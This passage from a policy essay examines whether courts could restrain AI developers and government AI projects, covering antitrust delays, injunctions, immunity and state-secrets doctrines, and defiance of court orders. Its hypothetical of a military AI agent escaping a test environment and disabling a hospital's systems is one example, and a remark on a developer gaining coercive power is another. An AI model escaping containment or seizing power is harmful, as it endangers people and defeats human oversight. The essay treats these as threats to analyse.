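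In a separate case, a second judge, Leonie Brinkema, also found Google's advertising technology business to be an illegal monopoly but refused to break it up. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) complains that both judges left Google with its "dangerous competitive weapons". Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in both cases. But Law360 also reports, in *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, that federal enforcers have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up big technology companies.

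The third failure was the Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta, the owner of Facebook. The FTC sued in December 2020 to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, which it had not tried to block at the time. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025, after nearly five years of litigation (Skadden, *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge*, 2025). The FTC had to show that Meta currently had monopoly power (Rosner and Jacobson, *FTC Loses Challenge to Meta's Instagram and WhatsApp Deals*, 2025). By 2025 Meta was competing with TikTok and YouTube.

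The FTC has appealed its loss in the monopoly case against Meta, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026. A spokesperson quoted in Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026) said Meta's "staggering market power" was plain in 2020. Meta answers that people now use its apps differently. It says in its appeal brief that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's news feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026).

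Technological change during their lawsuits helped both Google and Meta. It gave Judge Mehta a reason to impose milder remedies on Google, and it led the FTC to lose its case against Meta. If an AI developer pulled decisively ahead during a lawsuit, its monopoly would instead become easier to prove but harder to remedy.

Congress didn't act where the courts had declined to. In January 2022 the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 16 to 6 for a bill to stop the largest platforms from favoring their own products. The companies lobbied heavily against it, and the full Senate never voted on it.

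### Ant Group

China restrained a powerful company much faster. Ant Group, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, ran the payment app Alipay, which had about a billion users. Ant was about to raise more than $34 billion in what would have been the largest public offering to date. On October 24, 2020, Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, criticized financial regulators in a speech for holding back innovation. The regulators summoned Ma on November 2, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the offering the next day.

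By April 2021 Ant had agreed to restructure itself as a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. Ma gave up control in January 2023, and regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries about $1 billion that July. Ant did not challenge any of these measures in court. A share buyback the same month as the fine valued the company at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of its value before the offering.

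The regulators had real concerns, because Ant arranged enormous numbers of consumer loans while banks carried most of the risk. But the timing suggests that the speech mattered too, and no independent judge decided whether the suspension was justified. A government with this power could stop a reckless AI developer within days, but it could take control of a careful one just as easily, and nothing in Ant's case suggests that law would restrain the government afterward.

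### Lawsuits and AI timelines

The table compares these durations with a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios of AI development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would choose such AI researchers, working without humans, over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

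| Legal process or forecast | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | First regulating act, 1773 | Crown takeover, 1858 | 85 years |
| Trial of Warren Hastings | February 1788 | Acquittal, April 1795 | 7.2 years |
| Standard Oil | Lawsuit, November 1906 | Supreme Court upholds breakup, May 1911 | 4.5 years |
| AT&T | Lawsuit, November 1974 | Breakup, January 1984 | 9.1 years |
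| Microsoft | Lawsuit, May 1998 | Settlement, November 2001 | 3.5 years |
| Google search | Lawsuit, October 2020 | Final judgment, December 2025; appeals continue | 5.1 years |
| Meta | Lawsuit, December 2020 | FTC loses, November 2025; appeal continues | 4.9 years |
| Ant Group | Ma's speech, October 24, 2020 | Offering suspended, November 3, 2020 | 10 days |
| Forecast: superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | Some time in 2027 | Under 14 months |
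| Forecast: AI that beats top experts at nearly all tasks (35–65% chance) | November 2026 | Before 2028 | Under 14 months |

A lawsuit that began in November 2026 and moved as fast as the one against Microsoft would end in the spring of 2030. If the forecast is right, AI would have taken over AI research more than two years earlier. The delay could be longer, because officials often sue years after the conduct begins. Google first paid Apple for exclusive default status in 2005, fifteen years before the government sued.

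The forecast could easily be wrong. It relies heavily on an estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR, the organization that made the estimate, measures AI abilities and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters' views also change quickly. In August, the most bullish of them gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. But the mismatch would remain even if the forecast were off by a fairly large amount. If the milestone came at the end of 2031, a case filed in November 2026 that took as long as Google's would reach final judgment at about the same time, with appeals still to come.

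The comparison is unfair to courts in one respect, because most of these lawsuits asked a judge to restructure a whole industry, which required years of evidence about markets and prices. It is much simpler to decide whether a developer skipped a test that a statute required. A company could also build a superhuman AI researcher without gaining a decisive advantage, and a later judgment would still bind the company if the state could overpower it.

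### What a plaintiff needs for a preliminary injunction

A preliminary injunction could cut the wait from years to weeks. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the plaintiff must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order is in the public interest. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order sooner. If the judge does so without hearing from the defendant, the order lasts up to 14 days and can normally be renewed once.

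Suppose a state sues to stop a training run because the developer has skipped safety tests required by law, and the law allows injunctions. The state can probably show that it is likely to win if the tests are missing from the developer's records, but it needs to get those records quickly. Federal courts in California can accept a somewhat weaker showing, "serious questions" about the merits, if the balance of hardships tips sharply toward the plaintiff.

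Irreparable harm is harder to prove. In *Winter*, environmental groups said the Navy's sonar training off California was injuring whales. The Supreme Court held that a possibility of irreparable harm was not enough, and it gave great weight to naval officers' views about what their training required. A developer could argue that its model had never hurt anyone and that catastrophe was speculative. If the model was for the military, the developer could add that a delay would endanger national security. A state would have a much stronger case if an earlier version of the model had broken out of a test environment.

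In May 2026, Mehta declined for the time being to pause the order requiring Google to share data while the company appealed. MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* reports that he found nobody yet had a "concrete point of reference" for the harm because the details weren't settled. A company seeking such a pause must meet a test similar to the one for a plaintiff seeking to prevent future harm. A plaintiff who tried to stop a training run months before it began might therefore get the same answer, and waiting until the harm was concrete might be too late.

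Courts would also weigh the hardship to the developer. A two-week delay to one training run would hurt it far less than shutting down a service that millions of people use, so a narrow request has a better chance. Federal courts generally require private plaintiffs, but not the federal government, to post security for the defendant's losses in case the order turns out to be wrong. Few private plaintiffs could cover the losses from a long delay at a leading AI company.

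A quick court order can still fail, as one against Microsoft did. In October 1997 the Justice Department accused the company of violating an earlier settlement by forcing computer makers to take its browser along with Windows 95. Judge Jackson issued a preliminary injunction within eight weeks. Microsoft then offered computer makers a choice between an outdated version of Windows without the browser and a current one that didn't work. It backed down in January 1998, after the government asked Jackson to hold it in contempt, but an appeals court threw out the injunction that June. An AI developer could comply just as literally, for example by stopping the training run named in an order and starting a slightly different one, so a judge would have to define the forbidden activity carefully.

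### How far the record applies to AI

The strongest evidence that the law could constrain an actor with a decisive AI advantage comes from Standard Oil and AT&T, which were among the most powerful companies of their time and each obeyed an order or agreement to break itself up. The recent technology cases are less encouraging. The government won against Google and Microsoft but didn't get the breakups it wanted, and it lost to Meta partly because the market had changed. The delays in these cases are more worrying than the mild remedies. A mild remedy may be right when a company's offense is paying too much for default status, and a court would have reason to order more if the danger were a loss of control over AI.

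But none of the American companies could have resisted the government by force, so their obedience is weak evidence of what a company would do if it could. The best evidence may be the dispute in Bengal in 1779, when a company used its soldiers, who outnumbered the court's officers, to resist the court. This is a single case from a colony with contested jurisdiction, but it gives some support to the pessimistic view that a company able to resist by force would do so.

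Famous cases also distort the picture, in both directions. Historians don't write about most of the thousands of court orders that companies obey every year, which makes law look weaker than it is. But officials tend to sue companies they think they can beat, which makes law look stronger, and they sometimes give up. The Justice Department sued IBM in January 1969 and dropped the case thirteen years later, on the day it announced the AT&T settlement. A company with enough influence over a government may never face a lawsuit. When Guatemala began taking unused land from the American company United Fruit in 1953, the company lobbied Washington. The CIA helped overthrow Guatemala's government the next year, and the new government returned the land. Historians disagree about how much the lobbying mattered compared with fear of communism.

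The East India Company resembles a leading AI developer in some important ways. It was a private business with abilities its own government lacked, and it paid that government large sums. It also knew far more about its operations than the officials who supervised it. Ministers waited months for letters from India. California's attorney general similarly says he has waited a long time for documents from OpenAI.

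In most respects, today's AI developers are easier to control than the East India Company was. They have no soldiers, and their executives, staff and many of their data centers are within reach of American courts, whereas the Company's army was on the other side of the world. But a developer that used AI to gain real coercive power at home would be more dangerous to its own government than the Company ever was to Britain's, because it wouldn't have to move that power across an ocean to use it.

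The Company also had to ask Parliament to renew its charter every twenty years or so, and each time Parliament could set new terms without having to prove that anyone had broken the law. American legislators have mostly given up this power. A Delaware corporation's charter, for example, normally lasts forever. Legislators could regain the power over frontier developers by requiring them to hold a license that expires. Because AI is moving so fast, the license would need to expire after a year or two, and the first renewal would have to come while the government was still strong enough to refuse it.

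## Immunity and secrecy doctrines that protect government AI projects

An antitrust suit or an expiring license restrains an AI developer only if officials want to restrain it. When the government runs an AI project or has hired the developer, an injured person has to sue without the government's help, and government lawyers usually defend the case. The public may not know the project exists. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) predicts a permanent split between commercial AI and a classified national security track that outsiders can't see or measure.

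Suppose the Pentagon hires a private company to build an AI agent for cyberattacks and classifies the whole project. During a test, the agent reaches the internet and shuts down an Ohio hospital's computers while a patient, Keller, is in surgery. She survives but can no longer walk. She wants compensation and a court order stopping further tests until the agent is properly contained. Her case is invented, but commercial AI models did break into several organizations' systems during tests in 2026.

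### Suing the government for money

Sovereign immunity bars Keller's claim for compensation unless Congress has consented to it. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, Congress consented to claims for many injuries that federal employees carelessly cause at work. Keller would first have to file a claim with the responsible agency and give it six months to respond. If she then sued, a judge would decide the case without a jury and couldn't award punitive damages.

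The most important of the act's many exceptions covers "discretionary functions", meaning decisions that involve judgment about public policy, even bad judgment. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine alleged that officials had licensed it without test data that federal rules required. The Supreme Court let the case proceed because officials have no discretion to break a specific rule.

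Keller would therefore probably lose if officials had weighed the danger of a realistic test against its military value and decided to leave the agent connected to the internet. She would have a much better case if a written rule required them to disconnect the agent and a technician forgot. But the rule would probably be classified too, and plaintiffs would have little to rely on if managers wrote few binding rules.

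This exception blocked claims by people who lived downwind of the nuclear tests in Nevada. A federal judge held the government liable for some of their cancers in 1984, but an appeals court reversed the decision three years later because officials had used their discretion in deciding how to run the tests and what to tell the public. Congress created a compensation program in 1990, 39 years after the Nevada tests began.

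Two other exceptions would matter if the facts were slightly different. If the agent had shut down a hospital in Toronto, Keller would have no claim, even if all the mistakes happened in Maryland, because the Supreme Court held in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) that the act excludes every injury suffered abroad. The government also keeps its immunity for the military's combat activities in wartime. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the government and the makers of the ship's computerized Aegis air defense system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both claims and held that the exception doesn't require a declared war.

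### Asking a court to stop the tests

Keller's request for an order would instead fall under the Administrative Procedure Act, which since 1976 has waived federal immunity for people who ask a court to correct an agency's conduct and don't seek money. The exceptions for discretionary functions and foreign injuries don't apply to these requests. Keller would have to show that the Pentagon had broken a law or acted arbitrarily.

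The act still leaves large gaps. It excludes military authority exercised "in the field in time of war" and decisions that Congress has left entirely to an agency. The president isn't an agency, so Keller couldn't use the act to challenge a presidential order directly, though she might be able to sue the officials who carried it out. The Supreme Court has also held that plaintiffs must challenge a particular agency action rather than a whole program. Keller would therefore need to identify a decision, such as the approval of the next test, that the Pentagon would have strong reasons to keep secret.

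### Standing when the program is secret

Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Keller has been injured, but she has to link the hospital's failure to a project that the government may refuse to discuss. To get an injunction against future tests, she also has to show that they are likely to harm her again. Los Angeles police once choked a man during a traffic stop, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that he could seek damages but not an injunction, because he couldn't show that the police would probably choke him again.

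In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights workers challenged a law that let the government monitor foreigners abroad without individual warrants. They regularly spoke to people whom the government was likely to monitor, and some had flown overseas to avoid using the phone. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they had no standing to sue. A future injury had to be "certainly impending", and they could only guess whether the government was collecting their conversations. The money they had spent to avoid surveillance didn't give them standing either, because they couldn't prove the surveillance.

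A few months later Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked a secret court order that required Verizon to hand over its customers' phone records in bulk. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could now prove that the government had its records. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the bulk collection was illegal. The plaintiffs had standing only because Snowden had disclosed classified documents, and the government charged him with crimes for doing so.

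AI could make secret surveillance broader and harder for its targets to notice. Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that using language models for this surveillance erodes the rules that protect Americans' civil liberties. A lawsuit by three labor unions is testing who can challenge a different kind of AI surveillance. Their *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security use AI to search noncitizens' social media posts for views the government dislikes. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the unions seek an injunction under the First Amendment and the Administrative Procedure Act. Femia (2026), in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, argues that the surveillance makes people choose between speaking freely and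 protecting their immigration status.

The government's lawyers, Clayton and Jude (2026), argued in *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* that this injury was too vague. They said the unions relied on surveys and brief descriptions of anonymous members, none of whom faced an imminent threat. They cited *Laird v. Tatum*, a 1972 case in which the Supreme Court held that people couldn't sue merely because the Army's surveillance of civilians discouraged them from speaking. Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case on October 1, 2026, according to EFF (2026), a digital rights group that represents the unions.

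The ruling shows that plaintiffs can get past this stage in a case about AI surveillance, but these plaintiffs knew far more than Keller would. The government had announced much of its screening, and one agency reported completing 12,502 social media checks in the 2025 fiscal year. When Anthropic sued the Department of War over its exclusion from federal contracts, it also knew exactly what the government had done to it.

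Keller could try to learn more through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency withholds them. A requester doesn't have to show any injury beyond the withholding. Watchdog groups are already using the Act to seek records on AI. American Oversight (2026) sued in April for records on how agencies use systems built by the data company Palantir. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* describes another suit, over what the plaintiff calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models. But agencies may withhold properly classified records, and they sometimes refuse even to confirm that a record exists.

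AI companies can also lose lawsuits for lack of standing. Bloomberg Law's *Percipient.ai’s Software Protest Blocked by Full Fed. Cir* (2025) reports that an appeals court barred an AI developer from challenging an intelligence agency's refusal to consider its product. The court based its decision on who may sue over federal purchasing, not on secrecy.

### The state secrets privilege

Even if Keller has standing, the government can use the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court. The privilege's modern rules come from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). An Air Force bomber had crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued for compensation. They asked for the accident report, but the Air Force refused to show it even to the judge, so the judge ruled for the widows.

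The Supreme Court sided with the Air Force and set out a procedure. The head of the department that controls the information must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. The judge should look harder at the claim if the plaintiff badly needs the evidence, but no amount of need overcomes a valid claim. The judge shouldn't insist on seeing the document if the danger is clear without it. The justices never read the accident report, and the widows settled for less than the trial judge had awarded them.

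The daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report in 2000. It contained little about the secret equipment, but it described an engine fire and the Air Force's failure to install heat shields that its own orders required, which would have been strong evidence of negligence. The families asked the courts to reopen the case, but an appeals court refused in 2005, reasoning that the government might honestly have worried about revealing how the bomber worked.

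In Keller's case, the secretary of defense could claim the state secrets privilege over the agent's design, its instructions and the logs of the test. If Keller couldn't prove negligence without them, she would lose. The government could also ask the court to dismiss the case because a fair defense would require secret evidence, or because any trial would risk revealing secrets.

A federal appeals court accepted the last of these arguments in *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010). Five men said that the CIA had flown them to foreign prisons where interrogators tortured them. They sued a Boeing subsidiary that had allegedly planned the flights. The judges voted 6–5 to dismiss the case before the company had answered the complaint, although much of the story was already public. The government wasn't a defendant but joined the case to claim the state secrets privilege, and it could do the same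 in a suit against a private AI developer.

The Supreme Court strengthened the privilege in two rulings in March 2022. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about his treatment at a secret prison in Poland. A European court and many journalists had already concluded that the prison existed. In *United States v. Zubaydah*, the Court held that the government could still refuse to confirm it, because official confirmation might damage the trust of foreign intelligence services. Keller could face the same problem if reporters identified the agent that attacked her hospital but the Pentagon never confirmed it.

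In *FBI v. Fazaga*, three Muslim men in California accused the FBI of using an informant to spy on their mosques. The trial judge dismissed most of the case in 2012 under the state secrets privilege. According to FAS's *Court Dismisses Case Based on State Secrets Privilege*, he wrote that the privilege might mean "the sacrifice of individual liberties for the sake of national security". A law on intelligence surveillance lets judges examine sensitive evidence privately, and an appeals court later ruled that this procedure replaced the privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, but it did not decide whether the case had to end.

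These cases mostly concern spying and detention, but the privilege covers technology too. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* reports that the government used the privilege to defeat a patent and copyright suit over object-identification software.

A separate rule, the *Totten* bar, ends some cases without a review of the evidence. In 1876 the Supreme Court refused to hear a claim for the wages of a man who said that President Lincoln had hired him as a spy. It held that nobody can sue over a secret espionage contract, because the lawsuit would reveal the secret. Keller has no contract with the Pentagon, but the developer does, and it might have trouble enforcing any limits in that contract on how the military could use the agent. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a canceled stealth aircraft, the Court found that secrets prevented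 a fair trial and left both sides where they had stood before suing.

### Closed hearings in Britain

British courts can sometimes continue a case that an American court would dismiss. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, a judge may hold part of a civil trial in secret. The government shows its evidence to the judge without the claimant or the claimant's own lawyers present. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate challenges the evidence on the claimant's behalf but usually can't discuss it with the claimant after seeing it.

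Under this procedure, a judge could read the logs of the AI test and decide whether the government had been careless. Keller might win on evidence that an American court would never examine, but she might also lose without learning why. Her special advocate couldn't ask her whether the government's account of that day was right.

Britain also has a special tribunal for complaints about its intelligence agencies. People can bring a complaint without proving that an agency monitored them, as long as they show that their circumstances put them at some risk of it. In 2015 the tribunal found that the rules under which British intelligence received data from the NSA had been unlawful until the government disclosed more about them.

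### Suing the developer

Keller might do better by suing the private company that built the agent. Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case* quotes the Supreme Court as holding in February 2026 that sovereign immunity "belongs alone to the government", in a case about a private company that ran an immigration detention center in Colorado. A contractor that did exactly what the government validly authorized has a defense, known as *Yearsley* after a 1940 case, but it is a defense to liability, not a right to avoid trial. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable* (2026) explains that a contractor that loses on this point has to wait until the end of the case to appeal. Keller's lawyers could therefore demand documents and question witnesses before any such appeal, unless the government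 claimed the state secrets privilege.

For military equipment, the leading case is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash because the escape hatch opened outward, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that the manufacturer of military equipment isn't liable for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
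- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

The Court based its reasoning on the discretionary function exception. If juries could hold manufacturers liable for a design that officials had chosen, manufacturers would raise their prices, and the government would end up paying for a decision that Congress had protected.

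An AI agent fits the first two conditions badly. The Pentagon might specify how many weaknesses the agent must find in a network, but nobody can specify in detail how a trained model will behave. The Court in *Boyle* gave the example of an air conditioner manufacturer, which must still follow state safety law in designing the machine if the government specifies only how much cooling it needs. An agent that left its test environment against instructions presumably didn't conform to its specifications. The developer would have a stronger defense if it had warned officials that the agent might escape and they had then approved the exact test setup.

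The U.S. Supreme Court kept this defense narrow in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (April 2026). A Taliban operative who worked for a contractor, Fluor, at an American air base in Afghanistan had built a bomb with tools from his workplace and killed five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier badly injured while confronting him, sued Fluor for failing to supervise the operative. The Court let the suit proceed by 6 votes to 3 because the military had neither ordered nor authorized the conduct Hencely complained about. An Army investigation had found that Fluor broke the military's instructions. The ruling also casts doubt on the part of *Koohi* that protected the makers of the Aegis system.

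The three dissenting justices thought the Constitution barred the suit. Fluor planned to blame the military's decision to let a former Taliban member work on the base, so Justice Alito feared the company would demand sensitive documents and question commanders about wartime decisions. Contractors may respond to the ruling by charging more for risky work or refusing it. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that they would reconsider their risks and prices.

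*Hencely* helps Keller if the developer ignored the Pentagon's rules for the test. But if officials understood the danger and approved every detail, the developer could say it only followed orders, and the government could say the orders were a policy decision. Keller might then have no claim against either.

### What a company gains by joining a national project

An AI company that becomes part of a national project therefore gets some protection for choices that officials approve, and it can gain several other protections.

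One such doctrine limits patent suits. According to Patently-O's *Patent Suit Over NASA's Mars Helicopter Blocked by Government Contractor Immunity* (2026), a patent holder can't sue a contractor that infringes the patent while working for the government with its consent. The holder can only seek payment from the United States, not an order to stop the work. Knobbe Martens (2026) noted that the court in that case extended this protection to some commercial marketing of very similar technology. The statute has a matching rule for copyright. If the government consented to a developer's use of copyrighted books to train a national model, the authors could seek money from the government but couldn't ask a judge to have the model destroyed.

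The Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense, also shields companies from liability for damages or penalties that result from obeying an order under the act. If the Pentagon ordered a developer to reserve its chips for a military model, for example, the company's other customers probably couldn't recover damages for resulting delays. The act gives competitors a defense to antitrust claims when they cooperate under a government-approved agreement, so companies in a national project could coordinate in ways that might otherwise be illegal.

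A company with a legal defense against lawsuits may still have to bear the cost of settling them. The makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that the US military used in Vietnam, settled with sick veterans for $180 million in 1984. Two of them then sought reimbursement from the government, arguing that it had ordered them to make the product. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that the Defense Production Act gave them a defense to lawsuits, not a right to repayment. A careful AI developer would ask for that right in advance, since the Pentagon can promise to cover liability for unusually hazardous work.

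Congress can go further and protect contractors by name or by program. It protected companies that worked on nuclear weapons tests by turning lawsuits against them into lawsuits against the United States, which could then rely on the discretionary function exception.

Congress can grant immunity after a company has already been sued. In January 2006, AT&T customers filed *Hepting v. AT&T*, which accused the company of helping the NSA monitor communications without warrants. The suit relied partly on documents from Mark Klein, a retired technician who had seen a secret room in the company's San Francisco building. The judge refused to dismiss the case on state secrets grounds because the government had already admitted the general outline of the program. In July 2008, while an appeal was pending, Congress passed a law requiring courts to dismiss such cases if the attorney general certified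 that the company had acted on a written assurance that the program was lawful and authorized by the president. The judge dismissed *Hepting* and dozens of similar cases in 2009.

An appeals court upheld the new law in 2011, noting that customers could still sue the government. Some did, in *Jewel v. NSA*, but lost in 2019 because they couldn't prove standing without state secrets.

Companies could refuse to cooperate, as Qwest, another telephone company, did when it would not hand over its customers' records without a court order. Congress then removed most of the legal liability for companies that had cooperated, which gives an AI company some reason to expect similar treatment if it helps with a secret program that later turns out to be illegal. It can't be sure, because AT&T waited more than two years for its immunity, and a Congress that distrusted the AI industry might not grant any.

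As the government's orders to a company become more detailed, the company gains protection from liability but loses freedom to refuse something dangerous.

### The case for these doctrines, and other checks on secret projects

These doctrines have serious justifications. If Keller's lawyers obtained the logs of the test, a rival state might learn which weaknesses the agent exploits and repair its networks. Details of the agent's training could help a rival copy it, and a national AI project's main advantage may be a lead of a few months. Judges usually can't tell which harmless-looking fact would let a foreign intelligence service work out a secret. Without a privilege, a plaintiff with a weak case could also force a settlement by demanding documents that the government would pay to keep secret.

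The democratic argument for immunizing policy decisions is that officials who answer to an elected president should decide how much risk to accept in a weapons program, because a judge in one injured person's case sees only the harm. Even with this immunity, Congress could pay people like Keller without a trial, as it eventually did for those who lived near the nuclear tests.

Courts do not always defer to the executive in wartime. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled that President Bush's military commissions at Guantánamo violated American military law and the Geneva Conventions. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), it held that prisoners there had a constitutional right to challenge their detention, and struck down part of a law that Congress had passed to block such challenges.

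Those plaintiffs had advantages that Keller lacks. The government was holding them, so their injury was not in doubt, and a prisoner who asks a court for release doesn't need a waiver of sovereign immunity. The rulings also took a long time to help anyone. Lakhdar Boumediene was held at Guantánamo from January 2002 to May 2009. Congress responded to *Hamdan* within four months by authorizing new commissions.

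Officials with security clearances can investigate without meeting the requirements for a lawsuit. Congress's intelligence committees have a legal right to information about intelligence activities, and Congress can refuse to fund a project. Each major agency has an inspector general who can read classified files. The CIA's inspector general finished a critical review of the agency's interrogation program in 2004, years before any court looked closely at the program.

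These overseers depend on the executive branch for access. While a Senate committee was investigating the same interrogation program, CIA employees improperly searched computers the committee's staff were using. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the required legal notice. That September a judge ruled the dismissals illegal but didn't reinstate the inspectors general. Overseers also can't award compensation, so even an honest investigation of the hospital attack wouldn't pay for Keller's care.

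Whistleblowers may be the most useful check for someone in Keller's position, because they can reveal that a program exists. An engineer on the project could report the failed test to an inspector general, who can pass an urgent concern to the intelligence committees. The law forbids retaliation against intelligence employees and contractors who do this, but they can't sue to enforce this protection and must rely on the executive branch. If the engineer told Keller or a reporter, Keller might have the evidence she needs to bring her case, but the engineer could go to prison for disclosing classified information.

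## Whether governments obey court orders

Suppose Keller, the hypothetical patient injured when a Pentagon AI agent shut down her hospital's computers, brings a lawsuit that no immunity or secrecy doctrine blocks. Suppose also that a federal judge orders the Pentagon to stop testing the agent until engineers can contain it, but the secretary of defense continues the tests.

### What a judge can do about disobedience

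Keller's lawyers would start by filing a motion to enforce the order. The judge could demand an explanation, require regular reports or make officials testify under oath. Some disputes end at this stage because the agency gives in or the judge clarifies the order. But Keller would first have to find out that the tests had continued, which would be hard if they were classified.

If the secretary still refused to stop the tests, the judge could impose fines or jail for civil contempt until the tests ended. Keller would need clear and convincing evidence that the secretary had violated an unambiguous order.

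Judges have rarely managed to punish federal officials for disobeying court orders. Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, reviewed thousands of federal court opinions for an article published in 2018. He found that trial judges were willing to hold agencies and officials in contempt, but that higher courts almost always blocked the fines or jail terms. He thought contempt findings still deterred officials somewhat, because they were shameful.

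Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience, so the secretary couldn't escape it by stopping the tests. The judge would normally ask federal prosecutors to bring the case and could appoint a private lawyer if they declined. In April 2025 Judge James Boasberg found probable cause that officials had committed criminal contempt by sending accused gang members to a prison in El Salvador after he had barred their removal. An appeals court had halted his inquiry twice by the end of that year.

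The president can also pardon criminal contempt, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Ex parte Grossman* (1925). In 2017, President Trump pardoned Joe Arpaio, a former Arizona sheriff who had defied a court order to stop detaining people solely on suspicion that they were in the country illegally. Most lawyers think a pardon can't cancel civil contempt, because that remedy belongs to the plaintiff.

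Jailing the secretary would require someone to make the arrest. Federal law tells the US marshals to enforce court orders, but they answer to the attorney general. If the attorney general ordered the marshals to stay away, they would have to disobey either that order or the statute. The judge could try to appoint someone else, but that person would still have to get past the Pentagon's guards.

The judge might have more success enforcing the order against a private developer that was running the tests for the Pentagon. The order would also bind the developer if the company knew about it, and the company's bank accounts would be much easier for the judge to reach than the secretary would be.

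A president is even harder to compel or punish. Courts avoid giving a president direct orders and instead give them to the officials who carry out the president's instructions. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), a case about Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election, the Supreme Court held that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. A president who told the attorney general to hold back the marshals, and then pardoned the secretary, would probably be immune for both. The secretary would not share that immunity, and Congress could still impeach either of them.

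### Worcester and Little Rock

When a state government has defied the federal courts, the outcome has depended largely on the president. In 1831 Georgia sentenced Samuel Worcester, a missionary, to four years of hard labor for living on Cherokee land without a state license. The Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) that Georgia's laws had no force there, but the state kept him in prison.

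President Andrew Jackson probably never said the famous line attributed to him about Worcester v. Georgia (1832), "John Marshall has made his decision; now let him enforce it." It appeared in a book by the newspaper editor Horace Greeley more than thirty years later. Jackson did write to a friend that the decision had "fell still born", but he didn't disobey an order, because the Court had addressed its order to a Georgia court. The Court then adjourned for months, so it couldn't act on Georgia's refusal. Georgia freed Worcester in January 1833, after he agreed to drop the case. The ruling didn't save the Cherokee. The army forced them west in 1838, and thousands died.

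In September 1957 Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School in Little Rock, although a federal court had approved their admission. After a judge ordered him to stop, he withdrew the Guard and left the students to face a mob. President Eisenhower then took command of the Arkansas Guard and sent about 1,000 paratroopers, who escorted the students inside.

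Little Rock suggests that a court could prevail even over an AI company with armed guards, as long as the president was willing to use force and the company couldn't defeat that force. Neither case shows what would happen if the president were the one disobeying.

### Merryman, Youngstown and Nixon

In May 1861, early in the Civil War, soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland militia officer suspected of helping to destroy railroad bridges. President Lincoln had let the army suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a judge decide whether a detention is lawful. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the general holding Merryman to bring him to court. The general refused, and when Taney sent a marshal to arrest him for contempt, guards at the general's fort would not let the marshal in.

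Taney never ordered Merryman's release, though many accounts say Lincoln defied such an order. He wrote an opinion that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus and had it sent to Lincoln, who continued the suspensions. The army, however, clearly defied Taney's earlier order. It held Merryman until July, and Congress didn't authorize suspension until 1863.

President Truman, by contrast, obeyed a Supreme Court ruling that he thought was badly wrong. In April 1952, during the Korean War, he had the government take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he thought would endanger the troops. The Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* on June 2. He returned the mills the same day, and the strike that followed lasted about seven weeks.

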